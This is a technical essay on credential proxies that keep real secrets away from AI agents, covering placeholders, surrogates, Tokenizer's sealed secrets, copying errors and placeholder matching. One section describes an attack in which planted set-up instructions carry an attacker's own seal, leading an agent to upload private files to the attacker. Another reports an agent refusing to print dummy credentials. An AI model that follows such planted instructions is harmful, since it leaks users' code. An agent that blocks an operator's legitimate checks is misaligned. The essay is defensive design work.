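aiogram is a small example of the same problem. A Telegram token starts with the bot's numeric ID, and aiogram reads the ID from the token as well as checking that it consists of digits. Random digits would satisfy the check and give the program the wrong ID. Since the ID is not secret, the surrogate can keep the real number and randomise only what follows the colon. The proxy must then be able to replace it in the URL path, where Telegram expects the token. Varlock can do this if the rule allows it. The first draft of pull request 984 could not, and OpenShell's ordinary named reference would fail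 aiogram's check, so under that draft an aiogram bot would have needed the real token.

A surrogate JWT can't pass if the client verifies its signature. The client checks the signature with the issuer's public key, and only the issuer's private key can produce a valid signature. Many clients skip this check for access tokens because the service will check them anyway. Clients more often verify identity tokens, which a program uses to identify who has just logged in.

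### Secrets that the client computes with

Some web services never receive the secret itself, as with PostgreSQL's SCRAM login. The client combines the secret with the contents of the request, usually with a function called HMAC, and sends the result as a signature. The service then computes the signature itself and compares the two. If the client has only a surrogate, its signature will be wrong, even if the surrogate has the same format as the real key.

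The proxy can instead compute the signature itself. In Varlock, the operator writes a template for the message to be signed, such as `{timestamp}{method}{pathWithQuery}{body}`. The proxy signs the request in its final form and overwrites any signature the client sent. Varlock has a plugin for Amazon's scheme, SigV4, and NVIDIA has built the same scheme into OpenShell. OpenShell's proxy strips the client's `Authorization` header and signs the request again with the real keys. If the signature has to cover the body, OpenShell must first hold the whole body in memory, so it limits the body to 10 MiB. It can also send the body unsigned.

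fnox can't use temporary Amazon credentials because clients sign requests with them instead of including them in the requests. Aembit doesn't support every Amazon signing method by default, and tells users to configure uploads to Amazon's S3 storage with options such as an unsigned payload.

When the proxy signs requests, the shape of the placeholder hardly matters. Amazon's library only has to accept it and produce a signature, which the proxy then discards. Before discarding the signature, Varlock reads from it the region and service that the client meant to call. According to Varlock, signing at the proxy is safer than substitution because the real secret never leaves the proxy. Legitimate requests never need to contain the placeholder itself, so Varlock blocks any that do.

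Signing outgoing requests doesn't help a client that uses a secret to check incoming ones. When Slack delivers messages as web requests instead of over Socket Mode, it signs them, and the receiving program needs the signing secret to verify them. laitingsheng cited this and Discord's signed messages as reasons for passthrough. Discord's case is easier because a program verifies its messages with a public key, which the agent can safely hold. For Slack, the alternative to passthrough is for a trusted program outside the sandbox to verify each message before the agent receives it.

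### Only when a client insists, or by default

The documentation in the first draft of pull request 984 advised operators to use a custom placeholder only when a library required one. The reason given was that with OpenShell's named references, nothing in the agent's process looks like a real credential, so anything that does is a leak, and even a simple script like Morishige's can detect it. Once the sandbox contains realistic fakes, a real key that leaks into it looks just like them, and only someone with access to the proxy's table can tell them apart. Realistic fakes can also set off secret scanners.

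Someone also has to know the format of every service's keys and update the surrogates when it changes, because an outdated surrogate fails in the same way as an opaque reference. This work is unnecessary for the many popular clients that accept any non-empty string.

One argument for using surrogates by default is that a failed format check can be hard to diagnose. The client may give up before it makes a request, which leaves nothing in the proxy's log or the service's. NVIDIA's developers spent weeks on a Slack fault whose cause is still uncertain, partly because they had so little evidence to examine. A realistic placeholder would have ruled out one possible cause from the start. Agents also install libraries and write scripts that the operator has never tested. An operator who uses surrogates only for clients known to require them may not learn that another client does until a task fails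 halfway through.

Which argument is stronger depends mainly on who chooses the software. If the agent runs a fixed set of tools, the operator can test each one and use a surrogate for the few that need it. If the agent can install whatever it likes, the operator can't test everything in advance, and a suitable prefix on every placeholder is an easy precaution. The rest of the placeholder doesn't have to look like a real key. OpenShell's alias still has `OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV` in the middle, so a person or a script can recognise it, and it should satisfy any client that checks only how the key begins. Software that checks length or layout, such as Fernet or aiogram, needs the full surrogate.

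## Sealed secrets that only the proxy can open

Sealing a secret relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The proxy keeps the private key. The operator seals each secret by encrypting it with the public key, then gives the encrypted secret to the agent.

### How Tokenizer handles a request

Fly.io built Tokenizer to protect its own web application, not AI agents. The application was collecting login tokens for other companies' services. Ben Toews announced Tokenizer in July 2023, in *Tokenized Tokens*. A secrets store such as HashiCorp's Vault would have kept those tokens encrypted on disk, but the application would still have had to read a bearer token into memory to use it, and an attacker who took over the application could have read it too. An agent that runs untrusted code exposes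 its tokens in much the same way.

The operator first writes down the secret and the rules for its use. For a GitHub token, the content of the seal might be:

```
{
  "inject_processor": { "token": "<the GitHub token>" },
  "bearer_auth": { "digest": "<SHA-256 digest of the caller's password>" },
  "allowed_hosts": ["api.github.com"]
}
```

The first field tells the proxy to put the token into a header, by default `Authorization`. The second identifies who may use the seal, and the third says where the token may go. The operator encrypts all of this as one message, so the holder of the seal can't read the rules, let alone edit them. According to Fly.io's README for *Tokenizer*, a request then proceeds as follows:

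1. The client addresses its request to `http://api.github.com` and sends it through the proxy. It adds the seal in a `Proxy-Tokenizer` header and the password in a `Proxy-Authorization` header.
2. The proxy decrypts the seal with its private key. If anyone has altered the seal, decryption fails.
3. The proxy computes the digest of the password and compares it with the digest in the seal. It also compares the request's host with the list.
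4. If both match, the proxy writes the GitHub token into the `Authorization` header, removes the two headers meant for itself and forwards the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.

The connection in step 1 is unencrypted because the proxy has to change the request. Fly.io assumes the client and proxy share a private network. On any other network, an eavesdropper could copy both the seal and the password.

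The host list is optional, but without it, an attacker who controls the client could send the seal through the proxy to a server that repeats whatever it receives, and read the GitHub token in the reply.

A seal can also hold a key that the proxy computes with. Tokenizer can sign a request with HMAC or Amazon's SigV4, and it can log in to Google with a sealed private key. For a Google login, the client sends a request to Google's login address through the proxy. Tokenizer signs it, intercepts the access token in Google's reply, seals the token and returns the new seal, which works for about an hour. This helps with the problem that Chen and colleagues found in the Google Workspace skill, whose tokens would normally have come from Google after start-up. Fly.io's companion program SSOkenizer does the same when a person logs in through a browser.

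With the Google option, however, the client can override two of the sealed settings in each request: the user it acts for and the permissions it asks for. The seal can restrict which headers and formats a client may choose, but the *Tokenizer* README describes no way to restrict these two settings. If the company has allowed the Google account to act for all its staff, an agent with a seal meant for one mailbox could apparently request access to another. The operator would have to limit the account's access at Google.

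*Building a stateless API proxy*, on thea.codes, describes a similar proxy that Thea Flowers had already built for GitHub. Her team at Google ran many bots, and GitHub's tokens gave each bot far more access than it needed. Her proxy token is a JWT of about 900 characters. It contains the GitHub token, encrypted with the proxy's public key, and a readable list of what the bot may do. The proxy signs the JWT with its private key, so a bot can read its permissions but can't add to them. Google's version could allow `GET` requests to certain paths and refuse all other requests. Tokenizer's documented rules can restrict the host but not the path or method, so a seal for `api.github.com` permits whatever the GitHub token itself permits there.

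### What the proxy gains by storing no secrets

Tokenizer's only lasting secret is its 32-byte private key, which the operator supplies in the `OPEN_KEY` setting, so there is no database to back up or steal. An operator can run ten copies of the proxy without synchronizing tables between them, and can add a secret without contacting the proxy. The safety of every sealed secret depends on the program, which is small enough to audit.

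The price is that nobody can cancel a single seal. With a random handle, the operator deletes a row from the table and the handle stops working. A seal has no row. Suppose five agents each hold a seal for the same GitHub token, and one seal leaks along with its password. The operator can't withdraw the password, because the only record of it is the digest inside the seal. Flowers faced the same difficulty, and thea.codes lists three ways round it:

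- Revoke the real token at GitHub, which disables all five seals.
- Replace the proxy's private key, which disables every seal for every service.
- Use several key pairs, so that replacing one disables only the seals made with it.

The operator could also give each agent its own GitHub token, where GitHub allows it, and revoke only that one. A list of cancelled seals at the proxy would work too, but the proxy would again have to store and synchronise data. An expiry date in the seal would at least limit the damage. The documented fields of a Tokenizer seal don't include one, but the sealed access tokens from the Google login expire anyway because Google's own tokens do. An operator could keep the seal for the long-lived key in a trusted program and give the agent only the sealed access token, which lasts an hour.

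Even routine replacement of the private key takes some preparation. `OPEN_KEY` holds only one key, so a proxy restarted with a new key can't open any existing seal. To avoid an interruption, the operator can start a second proxy with the new key, seal every secret again, move the clients over and then shut down the first proxy. Resealing requires the original secrets. An operator who didn't keep them has to decrypt the old seals, which briefly puts all the secrets in one place.

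If the private key leaks, replacing it does not protect secrets that were already sealed. The thief can still open any old seal they find, including copies in logs, backups and conversation histories, and the real key inside remains valid until someone revokes it at the service that issued it. The proxy has no list of the secrets it has handled, so the operator must have kept one elsewhere to know what to revoke. If a proxy instead stores secrets in a table, a thief who copies the table also gets every secret in it, but not those the operator had already deleted.

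This makes it harder to judge whether a seal is safe to leave unprotected. Unlike a handle, which never contains the secret, a seal contains it in encrypted form, so a leaked seal is harmless in itself only if the private key stays private for as long as the secret is valid.

### Inside the sealed box

Tokenizer uses a standard construction called a sealed box, and The Go Authors' *box.go* (2012) shows how it works. The mathematics takes place on an elliptic curve called Curve25519, where multiplying a fixed point *G* by a secret number is easy and recovering the number from the result is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. The proxy's private key is a number *b*, and its public key is the point *B* = *bG*. To seal a message, the sender's program:

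1. picks a new random number *e*, and computes the point *E* = *eG*;
2. computes *eB* and derives an ordinary encryption key from it;
3. encrypts the message with that key and adds a code that reveals any later change;
4. puts *E* in front of the result and discards *e*.

The proxy reads *E* from the front of the seal and computes *bE*. This is the same point as the sender's *eB*, since both equal *ebG*, so the proxy derives the same encryption key. The sender can't derive it again because *e* is gone.

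Because *e* is new each time, sealing the same secret twice gives two different strings. An outsider therefore can't test a guessed password by sealing it and comparing the strings. A handle computed by hashing the secret would allow that kind of check, which is why zerobox doesn't use one.

The construction also determines the length of the seal. In *box.go*, the overhead of a sealed box is that of an ordinary box plus 32 bytes for *E*. The documentation of MetamorphicCrypto, another implementation, gives the rest as a 16-byte authentication code, so the total is 48 bytes. In the GitHub example, the labels, digest and host name take up 140 bytes when written without spaces. A 60-character token brings the content to 200 bytes, and the sealed box to 248. Base64, which makes the result printable, turns every three bytes into four characters and rounds up:

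4 × ⌈248 / 3⌉ = 4 × 83 = 332 characters.

Sealing one of GitHub's classic 40-character tokens with the same rules gives 304 characters, more than seven times as many, but that is still short for a web server. Apache, for example, accepts 8,190 bytes in a header field by default, about 24 times the length of the 332-character seal. Even a sealed Google private key fits, at 2,732 characters if the key and its settings come to 2,000 bytes.

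Line breaks in the header cause more trouble than its length. The README's sample code encodes the seal with Ruby's `Base64.encode64`, which inserts a line break after every 60 characters. A header can't contain line breaks, so anyone adapting the sample should use `strict_encode64`, which omits them.

### Anyone can make a valid seal

An intact seal proves that nobody has changed it since it was created, but it doesn't prove who created it. *Sealed boxes*, from the documentation of libsodium, the cryptography library that defined the construction, states that the recipient can't verify the sender's identity. Anyone with the proxy's public key can therefore create a seal that the proxy will open. Tokenizer prints that key in its start-up log because operators need it to seal secrets.

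An attacker can seal a token of their own, although they can't use sealing to extract someone else's, since they would need to know that token to seal it. Suppose they create a GitHub account, seal its token with `api.github.com` as the permitted host, and choose a password. They then put the seal and password in the set-up instructions of a public project, described as the new credentials for uploading test results. If an agent follows the instructions, the proxy opens the seal, finds that the password matches and the host is allowed, and forwards the request, which uploads the agent's files, perhaps including private source code, to the attacker's account.

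The request passes all of the proxy's checks, because the attacker wrote the rules that the proxy enforces. Tokenizer blocks requests without a seal by default, but that doesn't help when the attacker can supply one. Docker's proxy for stored secrets is safer in this respect, because it overwrites whatever credential the agent sent. The weakness isn't limited to seals, because a proxy that only replaces placeholders may well let the attacker's token through unsealed.

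The remedy is to have the proxy accept seals only from known senders. *sodium_crypto_box_seal*, the PHP manual page for the same construction, points developers who need this to digital signatures. Flowers' tokens carry a signature. Tokenizer could also require the operator to sign each seal, and the proxy would check the signature with the operator's public key. The proxy would still store no secrets, but an operator could no longer add one with the proxy's public key alone.

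The proxy could also encrypt secrets with a single key that never leaves it. Development Seed's *sealed tokens* describes a proxy that does this for requests in Amazon's format. It encrypts temporary credentials with AES-256-GCM, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so nobody without that key can make a valid token. Each token carries an expiry date, which the proxy checks. The purpose differs from Tokenizer's because the client also has the temporary secret key and signs its requests with it. The sealed copy only lets the proxy check those signatures without keeping a table of sessions.

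### Clients that have nowhere to put a seal

Clients can easily handle Development Seed's token because Amazon's format already has a field for it, the session token. Most services have no such field. If an operator sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a Tokenizer seal, an ordinary GitHub client puts it in the `Authorization` header, where Tokenizer doesn't look for it. The client also encrypts its request for GitHub, but Tokenizer has to receive it unencrypted.

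A client that checks the key's prefix will reject a seal before sending it. A seal begins with the random point *E*, so its first characters differ every time. They can never be `xoxb-` or `ghp_`, because standard base64 has no hyphens or underscores.

The Google login has a compatibility problem of its own. Tokenizer returns the new seal in a field called `sealed_token`, but a standard login library looks for `access_token` and would probably report that the login had failed.

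These changes are small for a company's own programs. The README's Ruby sample sets the proxy address and the two headers in a few lines and writes `http` instead of `https`. The changes are harder to make when an agent uses existing tools, such as GitHub's command-line program `gh`, or writes scripts with whatever libraries it knows. timflyio's *proxypilot*, a demonstration for Fly.io's platform, works around this by giving the agent's tools a dummy value and keeping the sealed secret in a second, local proxy.

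It runs two containers in one virtual machine. The tools run in the first, the shell, where `GH_TOKEN` is set to `dummy`. The shell's hosts file sends traffic for `api.github.com` to the machine itself, where the side proxy listens in the second container. The shell trusts the side proxy's certificates, so `gh` connects as though it had reached GitHub. The side proxy then picks the seal for that host and passes it with the request to Tokenizer, which adds the real token. According to its documentation, *TlsProxy*, the side proxy refuses connections to hosts that the operator hasn't listed.

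With this set-up, `gh` reported a successful login, and requests to OpenAI and Anthropic worked from the command line, Python and Node.js. One Node.js script had `my_api_key` hard-coded instead of the dummy value, and Anthropic's service still answered. The dummy is thus a sentinel, and the seal matters only between the two proxies. A client that checks the key's format would need a dummy of the right shape, but that is easy to arrange because nothing reads the dummy after that check.

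If the side proxy held the real token, Tokenizer would be unnecessary, but a process in the shell could have read the token despite the separate container. timflyio notes that on Fly.io's platform every container in the machine could fetch the app's stored secrets through a local interface. In *proxypilot*, the process can read the seal instead, which Tokenizer accepts only for `api.github.com` and only from the same app. The rules use a signature that Fly.io's platform adds to show where a request came from, rather than a password.

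The shell could still take the seal and contact Tokenizer directly, bypassing any logging or limits in the side proxy, and another machine in the same app could use a copy of the seal. timflyio suggests tying each seal to one machine, which would stop other machines from using a copy. The shell could still contact Tokenizer directly, because both containers are in the same machine.

### From seals to stored credentials

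In April 2025, Fly.io's *Our Best Customers Are Now Robots* proposed using sealed secrets for agents. Someone who wants a language model to sort their email could give it a tokenized login, which a separate machine would exchange for the real one. The sample output in *proxypilot* dates from July 2025.

In 2026 Fly.io launched Sprites, cloud computers for agents. In *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a post on the company's forum, a customer described running Claude Code in a Sprite and wanting to use Tokenizer so that the agent could call GitHub without holding a token. Tokenizer normally runs on Fly.io's private network, and the customer's tests suggested that a Sprite couldn't reach it there.

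Fly.io's eventual design for Sprites stores each credential, encrypted, in a database instead of giving the agent a seal, as Sprites' *Connectors* explains. The agent sends its request, without a token, to a gateway address that includes the service and a connector ID. Fly.io's platform identifies the Sprite, and the gateway checks whether that Sprite may use the connector and which paths it may call. Fly.io may still use seals behind the gateway, since its announcement, *Turn And Face The Strange*, describes Connectors as building on earlier work to secure its platform.

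Fly.io gives no reason for the change, but stored credentials avoid several of the problems above. Deleting a connector cuts off every Sprite at once. The gateway can also renew an expiring login by itself and keep the same address. A renewed token, by contrast, has to be sealed again and sent to whoever holds the old one. Since the agent supplies only an ID, an attacker can't introduce a credential that the organisation never stored.

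Connectors are harder to use with existing software than *proxypilot* is. A tool that always calls `api.github.com` has to be changed to call the gateway instead. Fly.io installs a skill in each Sprite that teaches coding agents to build requests to the gateway. This works for scripts the agent writes itself, but not for a finished program with GitHub's address fixed in its code.

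## How language models treat placeholders in their context

The model also reads the placeholder, whatever its form. It may have to copy the string into a command or file. Even if it doesn't, it may come across the string while working and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### When the model has to write the string

The model usually doesn't have to copy the placeholder, because code reads it from the environment. In a typical example from Infisical, which makes a credential proxy for agents, a `curl` command includes the header `Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN`. The model writes only the variable's name and the shell fills in the placeholder before the command runs, so the model would write the same command whether the placeholder had 13 characters or 332.

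Files can also hold placeholders. NanoClaw, a tool that runs agents in containers (and a different product from NVIDIA's NemoClaw), gives stub files to tool servers that won't start without a credential file. Every secret value in these files is `onecli-managed`. The tool server sends that string as its token, and a proxy called OneCLI replaces it with the real one.

Cardwell, in *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs*, describes a case where the model did need to know the placeholder. Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices, can take commands over a WebSocket, where it expects the token in the first message instead of in a header. Cardwell told Claude that its key was `__HA_AUTH_TOKEN_OUTBOUND__` and had his proxy replace that string in the first message. He reports that this worked fine. Claude had to reproduce 26 characters, most of them in ordinary words.

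A model can also copy a placeholder unnecessarily. For example, after printing its environment variables, it may paste the placeholder into a script instead of using the variable's name.

### Taking a placeholder for a missing key

Public code and documentation are full of strings such as `YOUR_API_KEY`, which mark where the reader should insert a real key. A model trained on such text may well treat a placeholder in its context as a key that still needs to be filled in. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) warns that a label like `API_KEY` can make a model infer that a credential is missing, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

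NanoClaw's developers evidently expected something similar. According to NanoClaw's *OneCLI Gateway*, every agent container includes a skill that explains the proxy. The copy of this skill in a public registry, Tessl's *onecli-gateway*, tells the agent never to say that it lacks access to a service before trying the request, never to ask the user for a key, and not to modify or delete files containing `onecli-managed`. The developers had probably seen or worried about these mistakes, but the rules don't show how common the mistakes are.

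An agent that broke these rules could do harm without anyone noticing. For example, it might mistake `onecli-managed` for an unfinished setting, ask the user for the real token and write it into the stub file. The next request would succeed because the proxy overwrites the token anyway, but the real token would now be in the conversation history and on disk, which the placeholder was meant to prevent.

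The mistake is easier to make after a failed request. A model that receives a "401 Unauthorized" error and then finds `proxy-managed` in the variable can easily blame the placeholder, often wrongly. If the request failed because the user hasn't connected the service, OneCLI's proxy returns an error containing a link for connecting it, and the skill tells the agent to show the user that link and retry afterwards. OneCLI's *coding agents* describes a similar skill that the company's command-line tool installs at each launch. It tells the agent to send requests without an authentication header, so the requests the model writes contain no placeholder for it to misread.

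Models can also make the opposite mistake and protect a placeholder as if it were a real secret. In Infisical's *How We Secured a Vercel eve Agent by Giving It Zero Credentials*, staff asked a support agent to print its Anthropic key and its settings file. The agent refused, although every value in the file was a dummy. Infisical attributes this to training against revealing credentials, so the agent may have refused without considering what the values were. The refusal did no harm there, but an agent could also refuse an operator who wanted it to check its own placeholders.

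A surrogate formatted like a real key probably makes this refusal more likely and the search for a missing key less likely. A surrogate made of zeros may not have that advantage, since `sk_test_00000000000000000000000000` looks about as unfinished as `YOUR_API_KEY`.

### SlotGuard's tests

The most direct measurements of how models work with different placeholders come from SlotGuard. Unlike the proxies described so far, SlotGuard is meant to hide private values from the company that serves the model. It runs on the user's side, replaces sensitive values before any text goes to that company, and puts the real values back when the model writes a tool call. The agent's own tools therefore handle real secrets, and Xia and Park say that SlotGuard can't stop a prompt injection from sending them elsewhere. The setup is useful for testing how models treat placeholders because the model has to write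 the placeholder itself whenever a tool call needs the value.

SlotGuard replaces credentials with format-preserving surrogates. It replaces file paths, host names and email addresses with labels, but leaves the harmless parts of a path readable. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder.

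Xia and Park compared this with the unmodified text and two simpler methods. Generic redaction uses bare labels such as `PATH` and `API_KEY`. Typed placeholders, which they modelled on a tool called VibeGuard, add a hash to the category, as in `__vg_API_KEY_<hash>__`, so that software can restore the right value later. Four models each attempted the same 200 synthetic tasks:

| What the model saw | gpt-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.3-70B |
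|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| SlotGuard's version | 98% | 100% | 89.5% | 93.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 20.5% | 21.5% | 38.5% | 31.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

All four models completed exactly five tasks under generic redaction, which suggests that their abilities were not the problem. Once every path reads `PATH`, no software can tell which file a model's answer refers to. Typed placeholders avoid this problem, so the low scores under them are better evidence about the models. But a typed placeholder such as `__vg_PATH_<hash>__` still hides a good deal of useful information, including whether the file is a Python script or a PDF and which folder it is in.

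SlotGuard does much better than typed placeholders on every model, but the comparison changes paths and secrets together, so it doesn't separate their effects. For a second set of tasks, Xia and Park took 40 file paths from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, and placed each under four different root folders to make 160 items. SlotGuard scored between 87.5% and 95.0%, typed placeholders between 26.9% and 36.9%, and generic redaction zero. Every item asked the model to pick out a path, so these results don't apply to API keys.

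Only one experiment removed the surrogates and left the rest of SlotGuard in place. It had 12 tasks and used qwen2.5-coder with 1.5 billion parameters, a very small model:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 12 | 100.0% |
| SlotGuard in full | 10 | 83.3% |
| Typed placeholders | 8 | 66.7% |
| SlotGuard without surrogates for secrets | 6 | 50.0% |
| SlotGuard without readable path endings | 6 | 50.0% |
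| Generic redaction | 2 | 16.7% |

The case for key-shaped surrogates thus rests on four tasks. If surrogates made no difference and the two versions of SlotGuard disagreed on only those four, one version would still do better on all four one time in eight. Two other results weaken the case further. Typed placeholders, which also replace the key with a label, did better than SlotGuard without surrogates, and 66.7% of answers were ready to run with or without surrogates. A larger model might also cope with labels that confuse a small one.

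The strong result in Xia and Park's work is about paths. It's still plausible that key-shaped surrogates help, since they keep a command or a database address in its usual format. But a much better reason to use them is that some client libraries check a key's format.

SlotGuard also didn't make the models consistently faster. The average task took less time with SlotGuard than with typed placeholders for Kimi-K2.6 (5.8 seconds versus 26.2), but more for DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.7 seconds versus 1.3). These times include retries. Xia and Park suggest that uninformative placeholders may have caused more retries, but they didn't test this.

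### Split keys and revealing labels

Xia and Park also planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions and counted how many the model provider could still recover. Typed placeholders left 200 credentials (23.5%) exposed, and so did surrogates used without the rest of SlotGuard. Exactly 200 of the planted credentials were split into pieces. For example, a program might print the first half of a key on one line and the rest on another. Neither half looks like a key, so the software replaces neither, and a reader can rejoin them.

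The full version of SlotGuard leaked none of the 852. It stores the values it has protected and searches later text for fragments and variants of them. Exposure therefore depended on whether the secret was found, and the shape of the replacement made no difference.

A proxy that gives the agent a placeholder from the start mostly avoids this problem, except when a service sends a real token in a reply, as Google normally does after a login. A filter that searches replies for complete tokens would miss one that arrived in pieces.

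The same test counted how many replacements named the type of credential. All the typed placeholders did, but none of the surrogates did. A reader who finds `__vg_API_KEY_<hash>__` in a log knows that the agent had an API key. A surrogate only suggests what it replaced, and how strongly depends on its format. The prefix `xoxb-` points clearly to Slack, but a string of 40 hexadecimal digits could be many things. Xia and Park warn that a score of zero for naming the type doesn't mean that nobody can infer it. The difference matters less when the variable's name appears beside the value.

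### How well models copy

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to repeat strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but did far worse on long runs of the same letter. When asked to copy 300 *b*'s, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters, and on other repetitive strings it sometimes returned nothing.

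The likely explanation is how models copy text. A model often looks for an earlier spot where the last few characters match the ones it has just written, then writes whatever came next there. This works in a random string because a short stretch usually occurs only once, but in a run of zeros every stretch looks the same, so the model can write too many or too few.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with strings made from only two different symbols. They repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The fewer they changed, the worse the models copied. Extra training on copying didn't fix the problem in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. They also found that a small model they had trained themselves combined matching of nearby characters with imperfect tracking of position.

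Models can therefore copy random placeholders more easily than simple-looking ones. Varlock's Stripe example, with its 26 zeros, is closer to the difficult case than a random surrogate of the same length. Current models may well copy a run this short correctly, but if one dropped a zero, a person comparing the two strings could easily miss it.

### A name, a surrogate and a seal

The results for random strings allow a rough estimate of how much length matters. Suppose a model copies 49 of 50 random strings of 3,000 characters correctly, and each character is equally likely to go wrong. The chance of an error in a string of *n* characters is then

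1 − 0.98^(*n*/3000).

Longer strings also take more processing. Models read and write text in pieces, confusingly also called tokens, which can be whole words but are much shorter in random text. With the usual methods of splitting text, a string of plain letters, digits and punctuation takes at most one piece per character.

| Placeholder | Characters | Pieces of text, at most | Estimated copying errors |
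|---|---|---|---|
| A short name, `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}` | 16 | 16 | 1 in 9,300 |
| A surrogate for a classic GitHub token | 40 | 40 | 1 in 3,700 |
| A sealed GitHub token | 332 | 332 | 1 in 450 |

The estimate probably overstates how hard the name is to copy, since the name consists mostly of familiar words, and understates how hard the other two are. Guo and colleagues used only lowercase letters, while surrogates and seals mix cases and digits. Their models also had no other task, and the string came directly before the answer. An agent may have to copy a key it last saw an hour earlier, or one that a summary of the session has since reduced to "the GitHub token".

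Even so, an error in one copy out of several hundred is tolerable if the agent writes the seal once into a configuration file and tests it, but a nuisance if it writes the seal into every command. A seal also takes up a modest amount of the model's context, less than NanoClaw's skill, which uses roughly 400 words to explain the proxy. The difference in length between seals and surrogates matters mainly when an agent with many secrets prints its environment, since 20 seals could add 6,640 pieces of text each time, compared with 800 for 20 surrogates.

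The forms differ more in the consequences of an error than in the error rate. If a model changes a character in a random surrogate, the result almost certainly matches nothing in the proxy's table. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes another system for hiding private text from model providers. If the model rewrites, invents or omits a placeholder, that system leaves the item unresolved. SlotGuard treats an unregistered key-shaped string as ordinary text. An altered seal also fails. An error in a sentinel that the proxy overwrites anyway has no effect.

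A mistake in a name is less predictable. Models rarely misspell familiar words, but they can write a plausible name from memory without checking it. Many of these guesses fail harmlessly because no secret has that name. But an agent that holds both `GITHUB_READ_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_WRITE_TOKEN` could write one where it needed the other. The proxy would then supply the wrong token without an error, because both names are valid and both tokens are for the same host.

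## How the proxy finds a placeholder and what it may replace by mistake

Even when the model writes the right placeholder, the proxy has to find it among everything else in the request. The risk of replacing the wrong text depends on the placeholder's form and how the proxy searches for it.

### Four ways of matching

The strictest method compares a whole header value with the proxy's list of placeholders. This works for `x-api-key: openshell:resolve:env:KEY`, where the value is only the placeholder. Many services expect a word before the key, as in `Authorization: Bearer <placeholder>`, so a second method skips a recognised prefix and compares the rest. OpenShell uses both methods. The second fails when the prefix isn't on the proxy's list. For example, GitHub also accepts `Authorization: token <key>`, and a proxy that recognises only `Bearer` would miss a placeholder there.

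A substring search looks for the placeholder anywhere in a piece of text. zerobox searches every header this way and replaces every copy it finds. In one of its tests, `PH-and-PH` becomes `s-and-s`. agentkernel, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, does the same in headers and request bodies. This works without any information about the service, but it also replaces copies of the placeholder that are unrelated to logging in.

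The remaining method splits the request into its parts and replaces the placeholder only in a named part. A rule in fnox names one header or one query parameter. If the rule names the parameter `key`, fnox replaces the placeholder in `?q=Paris&key=<placeholder>`. It refuses the request if the placeholder also appears in another parameter, the path or a header.

| Method | What the proxy compares | Placeholders that suit it |
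|---|---|---|
| Whole header value | The entire value | Names, random handles and surrogates |
| Known prefix | Whatever follows a word such as `Bearer` | The same |
| Substring search | Every stretch of the text | Random handles, surrogates with enough random characters, names with a closing mark |
| Parsed field | One header, parameter or body field | Names, random handles and surrogates |

A proxy doesn't have to search for a sentinel or a seal. Docker's proxy overwrites the header regardless of the sentinel's value, and Tokenizer reads the seal from a dedicated header.

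### One placeholder inside another

As with `key-1` and `key-10`, a plain search for `SECRET_1` also matches the start of `SECRET_10`. Names without numbers can have the same problem. By default, microsandbox would give secrets called `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN_WRITE` the placeholders `$MSB_GITHUB_TOKEN` and `$MSB_GITHUB_TOKEN_WRITE`, and the first is the start of the second.

One remedy is to search for the longest placeholder first. GitLab's developers had a similar problem when hiding secrets in the logs of automated builds. According to *Order masked values by length to prevent longer values being partially revealed*, the secret `prefix_mask` appeared in a log as `prefix_[MASKED]` if another secret was `mask`. Sorting the secrets by length fixed this.

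The longest-first rule works only if the proxy searches for both placeholders. zerobox searches only for the placeholders of secrets that belong to the destination host. If a proxy did this with numbered names, and only `SECRET_1` belonged to the host, it would never search for `SECRET_10`. It would instead replace the `SECRET_1` inside it, leaving the first secret followed by a zero. zerobox avoids this because all its placeholders have the same length, so none can contain another.

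For names, a closing delimiter is more reliable. The agent system dvergr writes `@@secret:BRAVE_API_KEY@@`, according to cljdoc, and the sandbox provider BoxLite writes `<BOXLITE_SECRET:testkey>`. The closing delimiter prevents `<SECRET:1>` from matching inside `<SECRET:10>`. This can still fail if a name contains the delimiter. For example, if the delimiter is a double underscore, `__sid__` occurs inside `__account__sid__`.

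A tool can also compare each new placeholder with those it already has, but it must check whether either contains the other, as well as whether they are equal. Suppose an operator typed `sk_test_` with 26 zeros for one Stripe account and with 27 for another. An equality test would miss the overlap because the two strings differ, even though the first is the start of the second.

### A placeholder that is also ordinary text

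Suppose a chat service takes the bot's token in the request body, so the operator has the proxy search bodies for the placeholder `__bot_token__`. Someone then asks the agent to write a set-up guide for other developers and post it in a channel. The guide contains the line "replace `__bot_token__` with your own token". The proxy inserts the real token there too, and everyone in the channel can read it.

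Comparing whole values prevents this accident, because the guide contains much more than the placeholder, but other accidents are still possible. In the first draft of pull request 984 for OpenShell, the proxy would have replaced any header value or query parameter that exactly equalled a custom placeholder. If the agent had searched a permitted site for the placeholder, with `?q=__bot_token__`, the site would have received the real token as a search term.

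Agent Vault, Infisical's newer credential proxy, rejects the placeholders most likely to match ordinary text in a web address. A placeholder must have at least four characters and include at least one letter or digit. It must also contain either a double underscore or a character other than a letter, digit or single underscore. `account_sid` fails because it could be a real part of a path, while `__account_sid__` passes. The rules still allow some risky placeholders, such as `v1.0`, even though Microsoft's Graph service has `/v1.0/` in its addresses. An operator who chose `v1.0` would send the secret in the path of every request to those addresses.

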